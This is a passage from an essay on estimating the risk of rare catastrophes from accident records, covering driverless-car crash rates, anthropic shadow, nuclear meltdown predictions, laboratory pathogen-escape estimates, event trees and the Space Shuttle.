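| A rate no worse than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The true rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20 percent better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of driverless cars by test-driving alone before selling them to the public.

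Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with passengers and in traffic. According to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

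The injury result is based on many crashes. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,020, and chance alone could not explain a gap that large. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88) were rear-end collisions.

The estimated reduction depends more on the choice of human comparison than on chance. It is 90 percent in San Francisco but 65 percent in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rate is much higher in San Francisco. Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study of about 50 million miles,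 which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish a separate rate for them. At the human rate that RAND used, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human average. With one death, the bound would rise to about 1.75. The national average is also a rough standard, because it includes freeways and country roads, where death rates differ from those on city streets.

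There is still indirect evidence that Waymo's cars kill people less often than human drivers do. They have had only about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Even allowing for chance, that is a reduction of roughly 85 percent or more, and crashes that injure people badly have much in common with crashes that kill them. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. It would be surprising if cars with this record killed people as often as human drivers do. But these reconstructions only test the software on mistakes that humans make, and it may make new ones.

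### One driver in 4,488 cars

In November 2025 Waymo began taking passengers onto California's freeways. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into the same active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred driverless Waymos from freeways. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

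Waymo says these incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not contradict its crash statistics. Those statistics cover only surface streets, because the company had too few freeway miles for a comparison. They also leave out mistakes that happen to hurt nobody.

The incidents do show that miles driven by one fleet are not independent trials. Suppose each driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a particular closure. If three unconnected people drive up to it, the chance that all three will enter is one in a billion. If three cars run the same software and see roughly the same cones and signs, and the first goes in, the others probably will too. This is a common-cause failure, and the whole fleet shares the cause. The two recalls Waymo announced on 20 November covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway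 Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The faults were entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

Shared software can also be an advantage, since one correction can improve every car if it works. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after similar incidents. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes the recall that followed in June. Waymo gradually brought the rides back from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

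Each correction also creates a slightly different driver. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so today's technology may differ from what drove many of the recorded miles. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to rule this out. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. It defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research and says that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each group. Each new release must first pass separate tests, and Waymo does not use the pooled record to approve it.

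Pooling the fleet's miles is reasonable for ordinary crashes, which depend mostly on what other road users happen to do. Pooled miles are much weaker evidence against a disaster caused by an update, because each release counts as only one trial. If a company had issued 30 releases without a disaster, the rule of three would exclude only a rate above about 1 in 10 releases, however many miles the fleet had driven.

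Telephone companies have already had a failure of this type. Littlewood and Strigini report that America's Bell telephone switches stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until 15 January 1990. On that day, a flaw in an update shared by AT&T's long-distance switches disrupted much of the network for nine hours.

### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

After a car crash or a telephone failure, somebody is left to record it. No one would be left to record human extinction, so every record people examine will show that it has not happened. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes the past look safer than it was.

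Imagine 1,000 planets on which intelligent life might develop. Half suffer a certain catastrophe, which ends the line leading to intelligent life nine times out of ten. Observers then appear on the 500 planets that escaped and on 50 of those that were hit. When they study their own history, only 50 civilisations out of 550, or 9 percent, find a catastrophe in it. The true chance was 50 percent. In general, if the catastrophe has probability P and wipes out future observers with probability Q, the share of observers who find one in their past is:

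P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

As Q approaches 1, this share falls to zero, however large P is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called the missing part of the record an anthropic shadow and applied the idea to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Some kinds of evidence are unaffected, because small impacts leave observers alive to count them and craters on the Moon remain whether or not anyone on Earth survives.

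Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall were more willing to rely on the human record in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A species with a natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year would have only a 10 percent chance of lasting that long, and at 1 in 14,000 a year the chance would be less than one in a million. They concluded that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. For the same record, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 67,000. The genus *Homo* is about ten times older than our species, and its survival suggests a risk below 1 in 870,000 a year.

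If the shadow argument is right, this calculation may seem invalid, because only a surviving species could do it. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall replied that survivorship bias was unlikely to change their bounds much. Their bounds also agree with the rates at which other mammals have died out. People can observe the extinction of another species, unless the same catastrophe would also have wiped out humans.

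The age of our species is also some evidence against a high extinction risk. Suppose the risk were 1 in 10,000 a year. A species would then be about 65 million times more likely to reach 20,000 years than 200,000, so almost everyone who wondered about extinction should belong to a young species. This argument fails if a species needs about 200,000 years to develop people who ask the question.

Other critics reject the shadow correction altogether because it ignores the evidence that survival itself provides. Suppose two theories seem equally likely at first. Under the first, a catastrophe that would certainly have prevented our existence had a 1 percent chance of happening, and under the second it had a 50 percent chance. Survival therefore had a 99 percent chance under the first theory and a 50 percent chance under the second, so someone who treats survival as evidence ends up about 66 percent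 confident in the first. Someone who takes survival for granted stays at 50 percent.

Philosophers have argued over a similar case for decades. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have lived to observe anything else, but it still seems reasonable to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Elliott Sober has defended the opposite view, comparing the prisoner to someone fishing with a wide-meshed net. The net would catch only large fish whatever was in the lake, so a catch of large fish is no evidence that small ones are rare.

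Christopher King and Jessica Taylor each applied this dispute to anthropic shadow in a 2023 essay. King's *Anthropically Blind* argues that the correction is inconsistent, because people choosing in advance how to update their beliefs would not choose it. Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that the correction fails even for people who reason as if they were picked at random from all observers, an approach often thought to support it.

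The critics have the better argument about how to estimate a rate. The prisoner's suspicion is hard to dismiss, and our existence is some evidence against a theory that made it improbable. But the example of the planets is still a good reason not to read a frequency straight from the historical record, because disasters did not all have an equal chance of appearing in it.

If the critics are right, a clean record counts as ordinary evidence of safety again, though that evidence may still be weak. The United States and Russia (formerly the Soviet Union) have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 and have not fought a nuclear war in those 77 years. By the rule of three, that record rules out only an annual risk above about 1 in 26. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated much lower bounds on risk, but warned that these offer no guarantee against dangers our ancestors never faced.

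## When one field's accident rate can be used in another

When a field has a good accident record, people apply its accident rate to machines that seem similar. The record also makes them confident that engineers who made one technology safe can do the same for the next. Downer describes an expert forum at which a manager involved in Chinese infrastructure said that the practices behind safe air travel would also work for nuclear power, and that the public would eventually accept this.

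Either kind of borrowing is sound only if seven conditions hold. When one fails, analysts can often predict whether the estimate will be too high or too low.

### Seven conditions

The record must cover many comparable units. A small fleet with a low accident rate will probably go years without an accident, as Concorde did, so an estimate based on its record is too low at first and too high after the first accident. Concorde's crash in July 2000 raised its estimated accident rate, but the aircraft was probably no more dangerous that month than it had been in June.

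The design and the way people use it must also stay much the same. Commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, roughly one for every million miles flown. Downer points out in *Book Review* that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. An old rate is too high if the technology has improved and too low if a change has introduced a new fault, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX, and the old record cannot show which has happened.

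For one field's accident rate to be used in another, failures should be mostly independent. When common-cause failures are frequent, people trust a long record too much, and multiplying the failure rates of backup parts underestimates the chance that they all fail together. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. According to Downer, the plant's safety assessments had wrongly treated its backup generators as independent.

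For one field's accident rate to be used in another, the loss from a single accident should have a limit. Suppose 99 accidents in 100 kill one person each and the other kills 100,000. The true average is about 1,000 deaths per accident, but a record of 20 accidents has an 82 percent chance of containing only small ones, which would give an average of 1. When the loss has no limit, or a very high one, the average from past accidents is usually far too low.

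We can expect aviation's long improvement in another field only if people survive that field's accidents and investigate them. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, nobody died, partly because the seats beside it were empty. Downer calls it a very close call, but investigators still had an intact aircraft and living witnesses. Anyone who assumes the same improvement in a field whose accidents destroy the evidence will predict too few accidents.

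Someone also has to notice the harm and trace it to its cause, or the count of accidents will be too low. A laboratory worker with mild influenza, for example, might take it for an ordinary winter illness. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* describes tests on a small group of laboratory workers who might have caught an influenza virus at work. The tests found no infections, but the researchers still called the risk of catching influenza in a laboratory unknown, because only a large study of blood samples could establish it.

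Finally, there should be no opponent who adapts to the safeguards. Before September 2001 most hijackers wanted money, prisoners or passage to another country, and airlines trained crews to cooperate with them. The hijackers of 11 September took advantage of that training and killed nearly 3,000 people. An estimate based on earlier hijackings would have been much too low for both the chance of such an attack and the number of deaths.

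### Which past cases to count

Even when all seven conditions hold, someone has to decide which past cases to count. One case belongs to many classes, and those classes can have very different rates. This is called the reference-class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that the climate of Madeira harmed nine in ten English people who moved there, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis who moved there got better. An English patient with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, and both rates could be correct.

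Venn's doctor could look for records of English people with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira. A narrower class is more relevant but contains fewer cases. If the doctor also matched the patient's age, occupation and medical history, there might be no cases left.

A passenger boarding Concorde in June 2000 could have estimated the risk of the flight from the accident rate of at least three classes of aircraft. Airliners in general had a very low accident rate. Concorde had never had a fatal accident, but it had not made many flights. Supersonic airliners also included the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144, which, as Downer notes, crashed twice and made only 55 passenger flights.

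Statistics alone are not enough to choose the right reference class. Knowing what causes the accidents helps, because it gives a reason to include or exclude a case. Concorde's design, for example, was so unusual that there was good reason to doubt the general airliner accident rate applied to it. If several classes remain defensible, it is better to report the range of their accident rates than to pick one.

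### Nuclear reactors

Reactors and airliners are both complicated machines that need extreme reliability, and industrial countries have built both for about the same length of time. But Downer gives two reasons why nobody can know a reactor's reliability the way they know an airliner's.

There are too few nuclear reactors for their accident record to demonstrate the reliability that the American regulator requires. About 400 were operating in 2011, before Fukushima. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined record would have been about ten times too short.

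Reactors also vary so much that experience at one plant is of limited use at another. Some use pressurised water, others boiling water or gas, and each type has gone through several generations. Builders also adapt each plant to the earthquakes and floods expected at its site. After Fukushima, designers are unlikely to put every backup generator underground, but they cannot collect thousands of small lessons about one design, as aircraft manufacturers do. The nuclear regulator has to predict reliability from tests and models. In Downer's view, the FAA only appears to do this.

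The most famous of these predictions comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed about 60 people, who worked on it for three years. They used fault trees, along with event trees, which start from one failure and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. They estimated that a reactor core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, and thought the estimate might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

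American plants of the types in the study had then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record could exclude only rates above 1 in 67 per reactor-year, so the estimate depended almost entirely on the calculation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says in its history of the study that such odds were realistic only if engineers had enough data and could imagine the important malfunctions. It calls this a "tall order" for an accident that had never happened.

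In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nuclear plants had run for only about 500 reactor-years by then, according to a forum post titled *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*. At the rate predicted in WASH-1400, the chance of a core melt that early was about 1 in 40. A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986, and Fukushima brought the number of destroyed cores to five. Downer cites estimates of one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years and one per 1,300 to 3,600, depending on what counts as an accident.

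Five meltdowns at one per 3,000 reactor-years imply about 15,000 reactor-years of operation. At the rate Rasmussen's team predicted, the expected number of meltdowns in that time is 0.75, and the chance of five or more is about 1 in 1,000. But the three at Fukushima had a common cause. If they count as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of at least that many is about 4 percent. At the pessimistic end of the team's range, 1 in 4,000, neither total would be surprising.

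The team predicted severe accidents less accurately. They expected most core melts to do little harm outside the plant, and estimated that an accident would force people to leave an area of 20 square miles once in 100,000 reactor-years. Chernobyl and Fukushima each forced people to leave a much larger area. At the estimated rate, the chance of two such accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been about 1 percent.

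This comparison is somewhat unfair because the team studied only American water-cooled reactors. The United States has had roughly 100 reactors for most of the time since Three Mile Island, so its record is very roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one core melt was about 22 percent. The American record is therefore compatible with the 1975 estimate, although the worldwide record counts strongly against it.

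*WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the predicted chance of a core melt with the records of three reference classes: American commercial reactors, commercial reactors worldwide, and the worldwide group plus the US Navy's reactors. It concluded, five years before Chernobyl exploded, that the prediction could not be an underestimate. Adding naval reactors makes the record longer, but their safe years are weak evidence about commercial plants because naval reactors are smaller and navy crews run them.

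*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that calculated risks might be too low because analysts assume plants always follow the safety rules, although inspectors and operators report more than a thousand violations a year. The analysts also assume that designs have no faults and that ageing does no damage. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission study published after 1975 found some errors that made risk estimates too low and others that made them too high. Years of operation had revealed common-cause failures that were less well understood in 1975, but also new ways for operators to recover before a core was damaged.

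An analysis can be useful even if its estimate is poor. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits Rasmussen's team with identifying key weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident.

The nuclear industry's main reply is that the old count is misleading because newer reactors are better and operators have learned from each accident. Rasmussen's team made a similar point in 1975, when they warned against multiplying their rate by 1,000 to predict the risk from 1,000 reactors in 2000. Cars and aircraft had become safer with experience, they noted, and reactors then under construction already looked better. This argument is strongest for discounting Chernobyl, whose reactor was unstable at low power and had no full containment building, and weaker for Three Mile Island and Fukushima, which had the two types of water-cooled reactor that the team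 studied.

Downer answers that if accidents at older nuclear plants are irrelevant to newer ones, so are the older plants' accident-free years. The industry cannot exclude Chernobyl and still count the decades without accidents at similar reactors. Applied strictly, the industry's argument would discard nearly the whole record and leave only calculations.

In the 15 years since Fukushima, about 400 reactors have run for a total of about 6,000 reactor-years, and no power reactor is known to have melted down. At the old rate of one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, the chance of having no meltdowns in that time would be about 14 percent. The rate may well have fallen, but the record is too short to show it.

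Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear regulation, wants regulators to follow the FAA by testing full-scale prototypes and certifying standard designs. This would make reactors more alike, so operators could learn more from other plants. But confirming a meltdown rate below 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would still take 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or 150 years of running 400 identical reactors.

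### Laboratories that make viruses more transmissible

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam announced that it had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. The work was meant to help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature.

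Other scientists feared that an altered virus might escape. As *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts, Fouchier and other influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such work while it considered the risks.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the government's pause and estimated the danger in four steps:

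1. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had reported 4 accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent a year. This was a minimum, because the 2,044 years included laboratories at other levels. A separate record from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) had 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 percent a year for each full-time worker.
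2. Computer simulations and simpler models gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak that nobody could contain. Multiplying the steps gave a chance of causing a pandemic of 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year, or 0.05 to 0.6 percent per worker-year.
3. Past influenza pandemics had infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population. If the new virus killed between 1 and 60 percent of those infected, about 17 million to 1.6 billion people would die.
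4. The expected harm was therefore between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

The article gives the lowest death toll in the third step as 2 million, which appears to be a slip. Its own factors give about 17 million, and the expected harm of 2,000 deaths requires a toll of about that size.

Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that general laboratory records did not reflect the precautions in Rotterdam. Staff there handled the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, worked in pairs with infected animals and had vaccines against H5N1. After a possible exposure, they would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. Fouchier gave each precaution a number and multiplied the numbers together. The table compares the result with Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate from the NIAID record.

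| Factor | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per worker-year in the chosen record | 1 in 100 | under 1 in 70,000 | 700 |
| Better equipment, training and working in pairs | no change | divide by 10 | 10 |
| Vaccination | no change | 65% fewer infections | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | no change | 80% fewer infections | 5 |
| **Chance of infection per worker-year** | **1 in 100** | **1 in 10 million** | **100,000** |
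| Chance of spread, before precautions | 5–60% | 5–60% | 1 |
| Treated workers shed less virus | no change | divide by 100 | 100 |
| Quarantine | no change | divide by 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not humans | no change | divide by 2 | 2 |
| **Chance that an infection spreads** | **5–60%** | **0.00025–0.003%** | **20,000** |
| **Chance of an outbreak per worker-year** | **0.05–0.6%** | **0.25–3 in a trillion** | **2 billion** |

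With ten people working in the facility, Fouchier expected less than one outbreak in 33 billion years, about seven times the age of the Earth.

The choice of record accounts for only a factor of 700 in the difference between the estimates. Fouchier used the same American reports as Lipsitch and Inglesby but counted each person with permission to enter a laboratory as a full worker-year, while the NIAID rate is based on hours worked. If Fouchier had kept all four infections in those reports, the rate would have been 1 in 17,500 per person, still 175 times lower than the NIAID figure. Fouchier left them out because none involved a virus, which lowered the rate by another factor of four.

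Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected that Fouchier had removed bacterial infections from the count but kept the years of work in bacterial laboratories. They also pointed out that the rule of three would have made Fouchier's upper bound three times as high. They named five places outside the United States, including Singapore, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, where viruses had infected people in or from high-containment laboratories.

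The remaining factor of about 3 million comes from the precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby called both the factor of 10 for equipment and training and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. From clinical studies, they estimated that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. Many workers in the original record already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so lowering the estimate for these benefits would count them twice.

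Multiplying also assumes that the precautions fail independently. But drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure, and every precaution in Rotterdam depends on the virus staying there. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported three incidents in which staff had sent anthrax, Ebola or dangerous influenza out of high-containment laboratories, believing the material was safe, so the people who received it had no reason to take precautions.

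A route like this needs its own branch in the fault tree, as the shared hydraulic tank did. If one in a thousand of the infections in Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate bypassed all of Fouchier's precautions, an outbreak would be 2 million times more likely than Fouchier calculated, even if the precautions worked perfectly in every other case.

In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) answered another critic by noting that the CDC incidents had infected nobody. Fouchier also accepted three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's points: the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu viruses, and biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus.

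The adjustment for ferrets changes the result only by a factor of two, but it also raises a question about how useful the experiments are. If the altered virus would spread poorly among humans, the experiments are less dangerous, but we also learn less from them about which natural viruses to fear. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, analysed 240 estimates of transmission in the two species. Differences in how well influenza subtypes spread among ferrets explained 66 percent of the differences in how well they spread among humans. Ferrets are therefore a useful but imprecise guide to human transmission.

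Fouchier also thought the predicted death toll unrealistic. Mild cases of H5N1 often go unrecorded, which makes the virus look deadlier than it is, and no ferrets had died after catching the altered virus through the air. But only six ferrets had caught it that way, and Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated that no deaths among six was compatible with a death rate of up to 46 percent. When researchers put the altered virus directly into the windpipes of six other ferrets, all six died.

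Fouchier had reason to say that the general record did not describe the laboratory in Rotterdam. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that extra safeguards might reduce the risk, and left it to impartial assessors to judge by how much. But the direct record of this research is very short. Fouchier reported a decade of transmission studies with no infections, and there were just over a handful of such laboratories. If six laboratories had each worked for ten years without an infection, the rule of three would exclude only infection rates above 1 in 20 per laboratory per year, because the record would cover just 60 laboratory-years.

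Even the longer history of influenza research may contain a missed accident. Some scientists think the influenza epidemic of 1977 began with a laboratory accident in Russia or China, which would mean that influenza research has already started one worldwide epidemic. Fouchier says that nobody knows what happened, and that the episode would not prove an escape from a modern high-containment laboratory.

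Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate may be much too high for the best laboratories, and its range is very wide. Fouchier's is harder to defend, because it depends on a long series of precautions working independently and leaves out the ways an accident could bypass them. Neither side had counted outbreaks from this type of research, so both had to estimate the risk from other laboratories' accidents and make assumptions about the rest.

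*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarised a fuller assessment that the US government had commissioned. The assessment largely avoided the disputed rates by estimating how much riskier it was to work with a modified virus than with the natural one. If workers catch both viruses equally often, their infection rate cancels out of the comparison. This is a good way to judge whether a modification adds danger, but it cannot show whether the total danger is small enough to accept.

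### Four fields compared

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each field meets the seven conditions, and "partly" covers a wide range. Airliners, for example, are rated "partly" on opponents because attackers adapt to airport security, although regulators assess sabotage separately from mechanical failure.

| Condition | Airliners | Driverless cars | Nuclear reactors | Laboratories making viruses more transmissible |
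|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many comparable units | Yes | Yes for injuries, not yet for deaths | No: about 400, of many designs | No: only a handful |
| Stable design and use | Mostly | No: frequent software updates | Partly: plants run for decades but differ from one another | No: each experiment may create a new virus |
| Mostly independent failures | Mostly | Partly: the whole fleet shares software | Partly: reactors on one site share floods and earthquakes | Partly: one unnoticed exposure defeats several precautions |
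| Limited loss per accident | Yes | Yes for one crash, less so for a fault across the fleet | Partly: an accident can empty a whole region | No: a virus can spread worldwide |
| Accidents survived and investigated | Mostly | Yes | Yes, but many lessons apply to few other plants | Partly: small accidents only |
| Harm noticed and traced | Yes | Mostly | Partly: meltdowns are obvious, but later cancers are hard to trace | Often not |
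| No adapting opponent | Partly | Partly: hackers could attack the software | Partly: sabotage and war | No: an insider could steal a virus |

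## Estimating the risk of something that has never happened

Fouchier, Lipsitch and Inglesby had no outbreaks to count, so they divided the path to an outbreak into steps and multiplied the steps' probabilities. This is a simple form of probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how likely a system is to fail from the probabilities of the steps that could lead to failure. Engineers can use it to estimate the probability of a disaster before one has happened.

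### Event trees

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) credit the 1975 Reactor Safety Study with the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. An event tree follows one failure forwards through the safeguards meant to contain it.

Imagine a chemical plant that could release a cloud of toxic gas over a town. Four things have to happen:

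1. A cooling pipe bursts (1 in 1,000 a year).
2. The automatic shutdown fails (1 in 100).
3. The emergency pump fails to start (1 in 100).
4. The valves that should seal the building stay open (1 in 10).

The probability of a release is:

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million a year

Each probability after the first has to be conditional, meaning the chance that a step happens given that all the earlier steps already have. If the steps are S₁ to S₄, and the vertical bar means "given", then:

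P(release) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × P(S₄ | S₁, S₂, S₃)

An event tree requires an estimate of how often the pump fails after a pipe has burst and the shutdown has failed, but routine tests only measure how often it fails under normal conditions.

Suppose that the shutdown, the pump and the valves all draw power from one room in the basement, and that 1 burst pipe in 1,000 floods it. The flood disables all three safeguards, so this path has a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million a year. The true risk is about 100 times the tree's estimate, although every failure rate in the tree was correct. Making each safeguard twice as reliable would cut the tree's estimate to an eighth but barely change the true risk.

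Even a much rarer flood would matter. The original tree gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of a release after a burst pipe, so a flood in only 1 burst in 100,000 would double the total. Anyone who reports a risk of 1 in 100 million is therefore claiming that common causes like this one occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 bursts. That claim can't be based on observed frequencies, because nobody has observed 100,000 burst pipes at such plants.

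### Counting the near misses

If a pipe bursts and the shutdown works, nobody gets hurt. The burst is still a precursor, because it is one step in a sequence that can end in catastrophe. Precursors are more common than catastrophes, which makes them easier to count.

Suppose 1,000 plants like this one run for ten years. The tree predicts about ten burst pipes and only a 1 in 10 chance of a burst with a failed shutdown. If the plants report ten bursts and the shutdown failed in three of them, the estimate for bursts was right, but the estimate for shutdown failures was too low by a factor of about 30. Each of those three events had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a release, since the pump and the valves would also have had to fail. Three such events in 10,000 plant-years give an estimated release risk of 3 in 10 million a year, 30 times the original. America's nuclear regulator began scoring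 reactor events in a similar way after the accident at Three Mile Island.

The Three Mile Island accident had a precursor. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the stuck valve in time. Eighteen months later nearly the same sequence began at Three Mile Island, with the reactor at almost full power.

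Analysts can use precursors in place of missing accident data only if people notice them, report them and recognise which accident they could have led to. Analysts also need good probabilities for the steps that did not happen, and these still come from tests or judgement. Some disasters have no precursors. In the example, a burst pipe that floods the power room causes a release directly, so ten years of reports from 1,000 plants would probably not show the most likely route to a release.

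### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates at NASA of the chance of such a loss ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

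The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011. NASA lost *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* on the 113th, in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39 percent. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million. Standard statistics put the average risk somewhere between 1 in 560 and 1 in 19, which fits the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and rules out the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

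However, the risk fell during the programme. Near the end, NASA used everything it had learned to re-estimate the risk, and put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. By those estimates, even the engineers had been too optimistic about the flights they were discussing.

Nobody had large statistical trials of the Shuttle to draw on, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out in comparing *Challenger* with AI, but earlier rockets provided a useful reference class. Feynman reported that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, about 1 in 24. Allowing for early mistakes that engineers had since corrected, he thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 reasonable for a mature rocket, and slightly better than 1 in 100 possible with special care. NASA's managers had set this record aside, arguing that rockets carrying people had to meet higher standards.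 The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before *Challenger* did not support the managers either, because by the rule of three they excluded only a risk above about 1 in 8.

Those flights had also produced precursors. Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the Shuttle's booster rockets. In one case it had burned a third of the way through a ring, which NASA described as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was happening that nobody understood. On the morning of the launch, cold weather stiffened both the main ring and its backup, a common-cause failure. Similarly, foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the Shuttle on many flights without disaster before a piece knocked a hole in *Columbia*'s wing.

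NASA's managers had seen the precursors, but each time an O-ring eroded and the crew came home, they treated it as a success rather than a warning.

### Igniting the atmosphere

The Shuttle estimates could eventually be checked against a record of actual flights. Physicists building the first atomic bomb had to consider an accident that would have killed everyone, leaving nobody to record it. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Edward Teller worried the explosion might heat the air enough to start runaway fusion, and took the problem to Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division.

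The physicists answered by comparing the energy the reaction would release with the energy it would lose. Nitrogen nuclei that fused would release heat, but hot electrons would lose energy as radiation, most of which would escape because air is transparent. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Teller and two colleagues wrote up a version of this argument in 1946. Where they lacked data, they chose the most dangerous assumption, for instance that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched, and the losses still exceeded the gains. But they conceded that the atmosphere might conceivably burn in some more complicated way, and called further work "highly desirable".

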